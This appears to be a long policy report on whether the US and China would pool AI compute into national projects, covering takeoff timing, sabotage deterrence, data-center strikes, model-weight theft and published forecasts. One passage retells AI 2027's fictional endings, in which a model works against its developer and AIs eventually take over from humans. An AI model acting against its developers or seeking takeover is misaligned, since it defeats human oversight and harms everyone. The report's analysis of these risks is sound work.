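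| Takeoff | 2-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 36 months | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Under Lifland's forecast, a project with a six-month delay has about a 30 percent chance of averaging less than 2.75 times its original compute and another 30 percent chance of averaging between 2.75 and 3.9 times. In the remaining cases, the takeoff lasts longer than three years or never reaches superintelligence, and the delay hardly matters.

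Average compute overstates the gain in research. By Redwood Research's formula, 4.5 times the compute makes research about twice as fast. If pooling finishes halfway through a 12-month takeoff, the remaining six months of work takes three months, and the takeoff ends after nine months. If AI does all the research and λ is 0.7, as in the earlier example, the takeoff ends after about eight months. Pooling with a six-month delay saves three or four months in these cases.

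Pooling would also disrupt the project while it was under way. If the project loses a fraction q of its original compute for s months before the pool is ready, the formula becomes

average compute = 1 + (m − 1)(1 − d/T) − q × s/T

Losing half the compute for three months of a 12-month takeoff lowers the average by only 0.125, from 2.75 to about 2.6. Disruption outweighs the benefit only if the pool is ready less than two weeks before the takeoff ends. The true loss is probably larger, because a setback early in a takeoff also delays the better AI researchers who would have sped up later work. The formula also leaves out the findings that other developers would have made with the chips they gave up.

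### How early a government would notice

The delay is measured from the start of the takeoff, so it includes the time officials take to notice it. METR's study of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks. If a government waited for a similar study before starting a six-month pooling effort, the average in a 12-month takeoff would fall from 2.75 to about 2.0. The government could save most of that time by monitoring developers continuously and agreeing beforehand on what counts as a takeoff.

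Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, the obvious measure to watch, differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a survey in which Anthropic's staff put the speedup at 4 times on average, and a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its own figures were too low. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, settled on 2 times. He expects an automated coder to arrive when the speedup reaches about 20 times, and he expects the speedup minus 1 to double every five months.

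On those assumptions, the automated coder was about 21 months away in mid-2026. Starting from the Anthropic survey's figure gives 13 months, and starting from 1.2 gives 33 months. Officials looking at the same evidence could disagree by more than a year and a half about when to act.

They would also need to know about models that developers use internally. The American voluntary framework offers access up to 30 days before release, but a developer could use a model for its own research for months before releasing it. Beijing has no such access, so it would probably notice an American takeoff later than Washington would.

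### Preparing in advance

In a 12-month takeoff, each month that preparation cuts from the pooling delay raises average compute by 0.29 times the project's original amount. Cutting the delay from six months to two raises the average from 2.75 to 3.9 times the original amount. In a three-year takeoff, each month cut raises the average by only a third as much.

The United States already prepares this way with aircraft. Airlines in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise planes to the military in return for peacetime business, and the Pentagon called on some of them to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan in 2021. A similar program could pay cloud companies to promise chips. This should cost much less than renting the chips, because customers could use them until the government needed them, provided their contracts let the owner interrupt their use.

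A government could also approve voluntary agreements between competitors early, draft orders for several situations and give key engineers security clearances before a crisis. Software takes the most practice. A project that regularly ran jobs on every make of chip in the pool would know which jobs failed. Anthropic already has this kind of practice, and Chinese developers could get some of it with FlagOS.

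Preparation has to start soon if forecasts of an early takeoff are right. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The later update puts the date at mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. An average American data center approved today would open in late 2028, after both dates. Contracts, clearances and software tests could be ready well before then.

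### Why a slower takeoff favors the state that starts divided

Pooling increases the compute of a country's largest project only if the country's compute is divided among projects and the takeoff lasts longer than the delay before pooling. If that delay is six months and pooling multiplies the largest project's compute by 4.5 (m = 4.5), the project gains nothing in a six-month takeoff but averages 3.9 times its original compute over a three-year one.

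The United States and China both start with their compute divided among projects, so the result also depends on which country pools faster. Suppose the largest American project starts with four times the compute of the largest Chinese one, as at the end of 2025, and pooling can multiply each project's compute by 4.5. If pooling takes China four months and the United States eight, the average American advantage falls to 2.6 to 1 in a 12-month takeoff, but only to 3.6 to 1 in a three-year takeoff. China might not be faster, though, because it could issue orders sooner but would probably need longer to get Huawei and Nvidia chips working together.

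A slow takeoff would give American developers time to add chips, which is a drawback for China. If OpenAI's compute and China's kept growing at their estimated 2026 rates, OpenAI's growth would cancel a 4.5-fold gain from pooling in about a year and a half. China would therefore benefit most from a takeoff long enough for the country to pool its compute but too short for the United States to build many more data centers or pool its own compute in response.

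## How exposed a pooled project is to sabotage, strikes and espionage

A country that can't match its rival's largest project in time could try to damage the project or steal its models. Pooling compute makes the project a more valuable target, but not necessarily an easier one. Spreading the chips over many campuses protects the project against missiles but does little against a software flaw that all the campuses share, and it can make theft easier.

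### The argument that states would sabotage a leading project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would not let a rival develop superintelligence alone. States would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, starting with covert interference and going as far as attacks on data centers. If every state expected this, none would make such a bid. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

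*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning and answers critics. A state with sole access to superhuman AI researchers might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use those weapons, so they would have a strong motive to act early. They would also have the means, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, and replacement chips come through a fragile supply chain.

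Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival finishes its project, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the MAIM threat predictable by discussing thresholds, agreeing on a ladder of responses and letting each other verify what large data centers are used for. A pooled national project would probably alarm rivals more than several companies selling chatbots would, especially if it worked in secret and took chips away from customers.

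How likely is any of this? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, each conditional on the ones before:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- China then acts strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

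Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, but the inputs are one researcher's judgments. Lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent, and raising each by ten points would give 39 percent.

### What critics dispute

AI improves in small steps, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a developer could therefore keep advancing without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable threshold, and that vague thresholds can deter too. For example, no state has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would trigger a military response. That example is a good one, but automated research seems a poor threshold because automation is also gradual. AI-driven work already uses part of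 Anthropic's research compute, and nothing obvious will mark when it becomes full automation.

Even with a clear threshold, a rival would have to know when a project had crossed it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that counting chips and data centers can miss better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 for this reason. A state might miss a breakthrough and respond too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud project for a race to superintelligence and start a needless conflict. Spying to avoid these mistakes could also raise tensions, because the spies could steal the research.

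Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. That is probably right for slower takeoffs. But Lifland gives a 30 percent chance of a takeoff in under a year, and in that case foreign intelligence agencies might spend much of the available time working out how fast the research is moving. METR needed eleven weeks to assess the pace of research at Anthropic, even with the company's cooperation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a sabotage regime can be stable only if each side can both see and disrupt the other's work.

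The risk of escalation is a more serious objection. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China might reasonably judge sabotage more dangerous than American dominance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects both sides to watch each other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from the race itself and would be worse without agreed steps for escalation.

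*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. Weak security may also reduce the pressure to attack, because a country that expects to steal its rival's models has less reason to destroy them. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM shouldn't want developers to adopt the strongest available cybersecurity, while people who prefer an American race to superintelligence should.

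Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney counters that compute is still very centralized. Both have a point. At the end of 2025, destroying the largest known campus of each of the five leading American developers would have left three quarters of their combined compute intact, but it could have stopped several of the largest training runs.

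The critics' main alternative is to make AI systems and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr proposes pledges not to attack, better intelligence, and data centers that are dispersed, hardened and actively defended. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends a more resilient AI industry, however fast AI progresses. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival would see heavy hardening as a sign of hostile intent. A game-theoretic model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* somewhat supports their pessimism. In its simplest version, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most growth, but each side still does better by sabotaging the other. The result depends on the payoffs the model assumes, and real leaders may value avoiding a war much more than it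 assumes.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that Washington rehearse how, and at what point, it might block a Chinese AGI project. The headline of Wilkins (2026), "Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes", goes further than CNAS's summary, which doesn't call for strikes.

### Covert sabotage of a shared system

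A saboteur may aim to slow a project without its managers knowing why. Large training runs already suffer from failed chips and unexplained errors, so a deliberate fault could pass for an ordinary one for some time. Unlike a missile strike, such a fault would leave the victim unsure whether to retaliate and against whom. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it, because a project is less worth starting if it is expected to fail.

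Pooling changes this risk mainly by connecting systems that used to be separate. If five companies run different software, a fault in one may leave the other four unharmed. A merged project that used one set of tools on all its chips could lose work everywhere at once. Keeping some of the old differences, including different makes of chip, might be safer, even though they make the pool less efficient.

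A project can also inherit weaknesses from its suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American national project built from today's components could give China hidden access, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. A pool of existing data centers would have this problem from the start. A new site with trusted components would reduce the risk, but might open after the takeoff.

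Sabotage could do lasting damage without destroying anything. Delaney notes that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, or claim to have done so, and the US government might then hesitate to use the model for military work. If there were several independent developers, the government could use another company's model, but a single project would need to keep an older version it trusted or train a second model separately.

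### Hiding a giant project

Covert attackers and missile planners both need to know where the important sites are, and very large campuses are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a small research group, can estimate a campus's power from commercial satellite images of its cooling equipment, and a major intelligence agency can surely do better.

The images don't show everything a rival would want to know. Epoch AI couldn't tell for certain from them which chips Alibaba's Zhangbei site held, and they can't show whose model a building is training. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1 from SpaceX, the outside of the building didn't need to change. A government that pooled operating data centers by contract or order could therefore hide the pool more easily than one that built a new campus.

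China might find it easier than the United States to hide a pooled project. The large Chinese sites that Epoch AI has studied hold only a small part of the country's compute, and outsiders know much less about where the rest is. The pool would still leave traces, because customers would lose access to chips, engineers would move, and data traffic between sites would grow. Spies and communications intercepts might reveal a pool that satellites missed.

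### The March 2026 strikes in the Gulf

Data centers have already come under military attack. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites, including two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

About six months later, on September 15, AWS said it could not restore some of the sites. AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and networks, so that a failure in one leaves the others running. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole Bahrain region offline. In the Emirates, AWS could not recover data stored in only one of the three zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left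 customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers had permanently lost data. AWS gave no date for recovery.

Iran's strikes support the claim that a physical attack can put a data center out of use for longer than a fast takeoff might last. They are weaker evidence about attacks on a leading AI project. The sites Iran hit were close to it and served ordinary cloud customers, while Colossus 2 is deep inside the United States and Horinger is deep inside China. An attack on either would also risk war between nuclear powers, which the strikes in the Gulf did not.

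Distance helped AWS's customers more than the division into zones did. Zones in the same region are close enough for one military campaign to reach several, as happened in Bahrain. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that customers moved work to other regions. An AI project could save copies of a model in distant places during training and resume from the latest copy if it had enough chips elsewhere.

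The Emirates are considering another possible defense, burying data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But Hendrycks and Khoja's point about size and heat still applies, because a gigawatt campus would have to carry almost a gigawatt of heat to the surface, where its cooling equipment would remain exposed even if the chips were safe.

### One site compared with ten

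Suppose one project has all its compute at one site, and another project of the same size divides its compute equally among ten. An attack that disables one site disables all of the first project's compute and a tenth of the second's. If the attack succeeds with probability p, the expected losses are p and p/10 of each project's compute, respectively.

A single site is easier to guard. Suppose an attack has a 20 percent chance of knocking out a single site that holds all the compute, and an 80 percent chance of knocking out any one of ten equal sites. The expected loss is then 20 percent of the compute with a single site and 8 percent with ten. Concentration lowers the expected loss from one attack only if it makes the attack less than a tenth as likely to succeed.

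The advantage of dispersal shrinks if an attack can spread. Let n be the number of sites, and let c be the probability that a successful attack disables all of them, as it might through shared software. Otherwise it disables one. The expected fraction of compute lost is then

expected loss = p × [c + (1 − c)/n]

With ten sites and a p of 1, the loss is 10 percent if c is zero, 28 percent if c is 0.2, and 55 percent if c is 0.5. Adding more sites can't reduce the loss below c. A project that worries mainly about cyberattacks would therefore gain more from separating its systems than from building more sites.

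If failures are instead random, and each site has an independent 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, the expected loss is 10 percent of the compute in either arrangement. But the chance of losing everything is 10 percent for the concentrated project and 1 in 10 billion for the dispersed one. The dispersed project has small losses more often, since its chance of losing at least one site is 65 percent.

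These figures count chips, but an attack could reduce a training run's computing by more than the share of chips it disables. If all ten sites had to exchange data at every update, a strike on one would stop the other nine until engineers rearranged the work. Methods that train separate copies of the model, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, let the remaining sites continue. Attackers could also do more harm by choosing an important site than by choosing one at random.

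### Central control without a central site

Developers can pool their chips under one project without moving them. Amazon's New Carlisle campus held 39 percent of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. If the five leading American developers had merged, the same campus would have held 8 percent of their combined compute. The merged project would have been less exposed to a strike on a single site than any of the companies that formed it.

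A Chinese pool would start out even more dispersed. Bayin Ulanqab, the largest of the Chinese sites described earlier, has about 4 percent of the compute inside China. Spreading chips across small sites makes them hard to combine for training, but it also means an attacker would have to destroy a great many sites to remove most of the pool. Interrupting the pool's largest training run would require destroying far fewer.

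Building a giant new campus would give up this protection. Berg and Ho's hypothetical 7.4 GW national project would put an exceptional amount of compute in one place, and replacing it after a strike could take years, since even Colossus 2 took 16 months to reach a million H100e. Using several existing campuses seems better if the project can train across them without losing much efficiency.

The managers and their systems would remain a central point of failure. If one group of engineers controls every campus, an attacker who gains their access may not need to attack the campuses. Backup teams and separate controls at each site would reduce that risk but slow the project somewhat.

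### Security levels for model weights

A thief can steal a model without controlling the data center by copying its weights, which are a digital file, and the owner may not notice the loss. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from RAND, an American research organization, sets out the standard framework for this threat. It identifies 38 kinds of attack, according to Irregular's publication of the same title, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

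| Level | Attackers a developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

A project that a foreign government saw as a threat to its survival would need SL5. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, points out that developers don't publish their security levels. Among outside observers in 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja called security at most laboratories "remarkably lax", and Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Security may have improved since then, but there is little public evidence that any developer could stop a determined state.

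The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed set of requirements published in 2026, targets SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers have to plan years ahead. A pool assembled in six months from existing sites would therefore probably start well below SL5.

Sites that only run finished models could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) finds that developers can build such sites today, using strict internal separation and devices that let data travel in only one direction. Research is harder to protect because engineers need to inspect models, change code and move results between machines. An automated research project would have to protect both kinds of work, since it would run its best model on a large part of its chips while constantly changing that model.

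### Fewer secrets to guard, but more valuable ones

The effect of pooling on theft is harder to judge than its effect on physical attack. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least one model is

1 − 0.95^5 = 23 percent

A merged project would do better if its chance of losing its weights stayed below 23 percent. It could put the best security staff from all five companies on one set of systems, with help from government agencies. But foreign governments would also concentrate their efforts on it. Forethought adds that they might attack earlier, before the project had finished its defenses, and that a large project has more employees and buildings that a thief could exploit. Forethought does not settle whether a single project would lose its weights less often.

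Whether pooling reduces the risk of theft may depend on who the thief is. Criminals and small states can't greatly increase their efforts when a target becomes more valuable, so better defenses should keep more of them out. China can greatly increase its efforts, so Forethought expects centralization to do more to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China.

Spreading a project across more sites makes its model weights easier to steal. If ten sites each hold a copy and each has an independent 5 percent chance of a breach, the chance of losing the weights is about 40 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single site with the same security. A project could reduce the risk by keeping its best model at a few secure campuses and using the others for small experiments. It would then have fewer chips for running that model to do AI research, and a strike on the secure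 campuses would do more damage.

Research ideas are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to steal them and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some ideas. A merger gives more researchers access to the same secrets unless managers divide the work. Strict divisions would protect the ideas, but the project would lose some of the benefit of letting its teams learn from one another.

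### What a thief can do without the compute

A country that steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, as China does in *AI 2027*. For some uses, the weights are most of what it needs. A few racks of chips can run enough copies to help with hacking or weapons research, and China's H20s are well suited to running them. But the weights don't include the training code, the data or the results of failed experiments, and the country still needs enough chips to run the model on a large scale or develop a better one. Delaney makes this point about China, which might fail to keep up with the United States even if it had the same models.

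A rough calculation shows how much compute matters after a theft. Suppose OpenAI has 7 million H100e and China has 4.2 million, as estimated for the end of 2026, and China erases OpenAI's six-month lead by stealing a model. Suppose also that AI does all the research on both sides and that progress grows with compute to the power of 0.7, the illustrative value of λ used earlier. The table shows how long OpenAI would need to rebuild a lead equal to six months of its own progress.

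| China's largest project | OpenAI's compute advantage | OpenAI's research speed advantage | Time to rebuild the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of China's compute | 11 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 7 months |
| 50% of China's compute | 3.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 11 months |
| All of China's compute | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 20 months |

The estimates assume that China can use its chips as well as OpenAI can, that it can continue the research from the weights alone, and that it steals nothing more. If China had weaker chips or lacked the training code, OpenAI would regain its lead sooner. Repeated thefts could prevent OpenAI from regaining it.

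A lagging country therefore gains more from pooling its chips and stealing a model than from doing either alone. The theft spares it the research needed to catch up, but it would soon fall behind again if its chips were still scattered. A leading country that sees its rival pooling compute has an extra reason to improve its security, because each successful theft would then reduce its lead by more.

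## How scenario forecasts model centralization

*AI 2027* combines most of these elements. In its scenario, China pools its chips and steals an American model but stays behind, while the US government plans to merge American companies if their lead is threatened. *AI 2027* includes published figures for its scenario, so anyone can compare them with what had happened by December 2026.

### The compute forecast behind *AI 2027*

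Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected 100 million by the end of 2027, or growth of about 2.25 times a year. Chips would improve 1.35 times a year, and factories would make 1.65 times as many each year. Dean expected the main limits to be high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of capacity for the processors, since AI chips used at most 3 percent of its most advanced production lines in 2023.

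Dean's example of a leading company, OpenAI, had about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 5 percent of the world's compute. Dean projected that the leader would have 20 percent by the end of 2027. Its compute would grow about 40-fold, because the world's stock would grow tenfold and the leader's share fourfold. Dean expected this to happen without government action, as rising revenue led Microsoft, Amazon and others to build for the leading developers, crowding out smaller customers. Google would also move chips from its other products to general AI, which would go from using about 30 percent of its stock to 90 percent.

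China would keep using about 13 percent of the world's compute, including machines in Malaysia and Singapore. But the share of world compute it used to develop general AI would rise from 2 or 3 percent to 12 percent, all of it in a single national project. The leading American company would then have 1.7 times as much compute as that project.

For that to happen, China would have to divert most of its chips from video recommendations, business services and other uses, and its companies would have to give up control of those chips. Dean calls the forecast uncertain but informed. That seems fair for the American part, which extends trends in spending and chip production, but the Chinese part depends on a political decision that such trends can't predict.

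### How the two national projects form

In *AI 2027*, the leading companies are the fictional OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, decides to nationalize AI research, starting with a system for companies to share information. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent and share their data, methods and compute. The government also starts building a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By this point, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to Tianwan.

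Sending new chips to one site can concentrate a country's compute quickly if the stock is growing fast. If the stock grows 2.25 times in a year and 80 percent of the new chips go to one site, that site has 44 percent of the total by the end of the year. China's actual stock probably grew only about 1.5 times in 2026, and at that rate the site would have 27 percent. This method of centralizing compute is slower for a country that is short of chips.

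In the scenario, Tianwan has 60 percent of China's compute by August 2027, equivalent to 5 million H100s and drawing 4 GW. DeepCent uses another 15 percent elsewhere for less sensitive work. China leaves some sites out because their security is too weak to withstand American cyberattacks.

In *AI 2027*, the US government first considers taking over OpenBrain in February 2027, when the company shows officials a new model, Agent-2. Advisers from the technology industry talk the president out of it, and China steals the model soon afterward. In August, with AI doing most AI research, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centers of trailing companies. That would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a note that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives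 resisted.

The two endings diverge in October, after researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the race ending, they keep using it and the American companies stay separate. OpenBrain's lead still grows from two months to three by November, and the AIs of both countries eventually take over from humans.

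In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a more transparent model that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. DeepCent begins to catch up. In November the president persuades the heads of the other developers to accept a "soft nationalization" in return for places in the merged project. The government then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five companies' general AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The United States has 70 percent of the world's compute, but OpenBrain ends up with only 50 percent because the remaining US compute is in small clusters, does critical work or would be too hard to secure.

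The merger therefore offsets only part of the slowdown caused by caution. Even if research sped up in proportion to compute, 2.5 times the compute would raise a 20-fold speedup to 50-fold, which is still below the old pace. By Redwood Research's formula, the speedup would be only about 30-fold. The scenario is also optimistic in giving OpenBrain the compute in about a month. About six months would be more realistic, though cooperative owners could hand over some running data centers sooner.

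The Act as it stands doesn't let the president order a merger, so the story's version of the law is plausible only because the companies agree. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, writes that the group does not predict full nationalization but expects AI companies to end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners".

### Why the authors expect a pooled China to stay behind

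Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied with an example in which China has 15 percent of world compute and pools 10 percentage points of it, starting in 2026 and nearly finishing in 2027. The leading American company would have 15 to 20 percent of world compute. The group considered this example generous to China because it assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its chip controls poorly, that China would pool quickly and almost completely, and that the United States would hardly pool at all. Changing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead.

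Ten points out of 15 is only two thirds, though, and the group's publications differ on how large the Chinese project would be.

| Version | China's share of world compute | Chinese project's share | American leader's share | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute forecast, end of 2027 | 13% | 12% | 20% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Scenario's main text, August 2027 | 10% | About 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
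| Scenario's note on Tianwan, August 2027 | 10% | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Follow-up, 2026–2027 | 15% | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 to 1 |

China stays behind in every version, but the gap varies enough to affect how fast DeepCent's research goes. In August 2027, DeepCent's research moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute. Under Redwood Research's formula, OpenBrain would be only 1.4 times as fast with a 2 to 1 compute advantage, and 1.6 times as fast with 2.7 to 1. Either the scenario assumes a higher return to compute, or OpenBrain's better AI researchers account for part of the difference.

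### Forecasts of an American national project

The best-known earlier prediction of centralization is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

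Aschenbrenner's main argument for the project is security. He argues that private companies couldn't stop China from stealing their models, so they would lose any lead they built. The discovery of Chinese spies in American labs might prompt the US government to act. He expects officials to be late and clumsy, as they were with the atomic bomb. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full effort began only in December 1941, and Enrico Fermi at first received just $6,000 for research.

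Aschenbrenner wants the project to use every available chip but doesn't estimate how many that would be, or what share of America's compute it could use. His argument is therefore about who should control superintelligence and how to protect it, and would apply even if American companies already had far more compute than China.

Berg and Ho supply the missing numbers without predicting that a project will happen. They define it as one that the government starts, that consolidates private compute, and that gets as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. Apollo's peak share would be about $244 billion a year today. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers gives similar spending and 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. A 100-day training run on all of them at 40 percent utilization and 8-bit precision would use

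27 million × 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds = about 2 × 10^29 FLOP

The project would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI had thought developers might reach this scale around 2030, so the project would bring it forward by about two years. Berg and Ho attribute roughly one of those years to consolidation, which would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five even without new money.

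The analysis doesn't model China or estimate how much longer the American lead would be. Two years of faster growth in training runs also amounts to less than two years of AI progress, because much of that progress comes from better algorithms. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what a determined government could do, since it leaves out political obstacles and assumes Taiwan keeps delivering chips.

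### Forecasts from national totals

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because Washington closes the loopholes that let Chinese developers smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models by training on those models' answers (distillation). In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes open or loosens its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China. Anthropic would benefit from such controls because they hold back its foreign competitors.

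Neither outcome includes pooling of compute in either country, and pooling could weaken the first outcome considerably. If the leading American project has 15 percent of its country's compute, an 11 to 1 national advantage gives it 1.65 times as much compute as all of China. If a Chinese project had two thirds of China's compute, the American project would have 2.5 times as much. China would still be behind, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would be harder to keep than one would expect from the national ratio.

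*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. China's share rises from 11 to 15 percent, Europe's stays near 5 percent, and the United States has a little under 70 percent. In the epilogue, a more ambitious Europe reaches 15 percent, with most of the gain coming out of the American share. The scenario's argument is that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosted so much of the world's compute. Regional totals suit this argument because Europe's bargaining power depends more on where the data centers are than on how many projects use them.

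These figures would be misleading in a comparison of American and Chinese projects, partly because they are in gigawatts. China has 11 percent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent measured in H100 equivalents, because its chips do less computation per watt. If that gap persisted, China's projected 15 percent share would be only about 7 percent in H100 equivalents.

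The table compares the forecasts.

| Forecast | Who pools | How much | When | Means | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | China | 12 of its 13 points of world compute | By end of 2027 | One national effort | Leader has 1.7 times China's project |
| *AI 2027*, both endings | China | Almost half, then almost all | Mid-2026 to August 2027 | Nationalization, new chips sent to one site | China stays a few months behind |
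| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | United States | From 20% to 50% of world compute | November 2027 | Defense Production Act, with companies' consent | Protects the lead while research slows |
| AI Futures Project follow-up | China | 10 of its 15 points | 2026 to 2027 | One national effort | Leader has 1.5 to 2 times China's project |
| Situational Awareness | United States | No figure | By 2027 or 2028 | Near-voluntary merger, joint venture | Keeps China from stealing the lead |
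| Berg and Ho | United States | 27 million H100e | By end of 2027 | Public money and consolidation | Not estimated; training runs come two years sooner |
| Anthropic | Nobody | None | By 2028 | Export controls | 12–24 months if strict, near parity if not |
| *Europe 2031* | Nobody | None | By 2031 | Data center construction | Not estimated |

### The forecasts compared with 2026

Dean's American numbers have held up well. Dean forecast 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted about 20 million. Dean forecast 40 million for the end of 2026, while the total would reach about 52 million if the latest growth rate continued. Dean expected the leading company to use 9 percent of the world's compute in late 2025 and 14 percent over the year to March 2027. OpenAI used 9 to 11 percent at the end of 2025, depending on how many delivered chips were running, and may have about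 13 percent now.

OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated this compute through rental contracts, much as Dean predicted. But xAI now rents many of its chips to Anthropic and Google, whereas Dean expected it to use them all itself. This suggests that compute moves between competitors more easily than Dean assumed.

Estimates of China's share of the world's compute depend on which chips are counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas Dean's forecast gave the four largest alone 8 or 9 percent. ChinaTalk included smuggled and rented chips and put the share at 14 percent, close to what Dean and the follow-up assumed. But China's stock has since grown more slowly than the world's. The estimates of 4.2 to 6.2 million H100e for the end of 2026 are 8 to 12 percent of a world total of 52 million, and the low end could fall to about 6 percent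 if China lost the rented chips.

The prediction that China would pool its compute has fared worst. AI 2027 predicted that almost half of China's compute would be working for one collective by mid-2026, and it described its forecasts through the end of 2026 as better grounded than its later ones. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of such a collective. China's largest AI project probably has 10 to 15 percent of the country's compute. State funds hold small stakes in several competing developers, but this doesn't amount to pooling. The government-led computing centers that Tao describes are spreading across many regions rather than concentrating compute at one site, as the scenario predicted for Tianwan.

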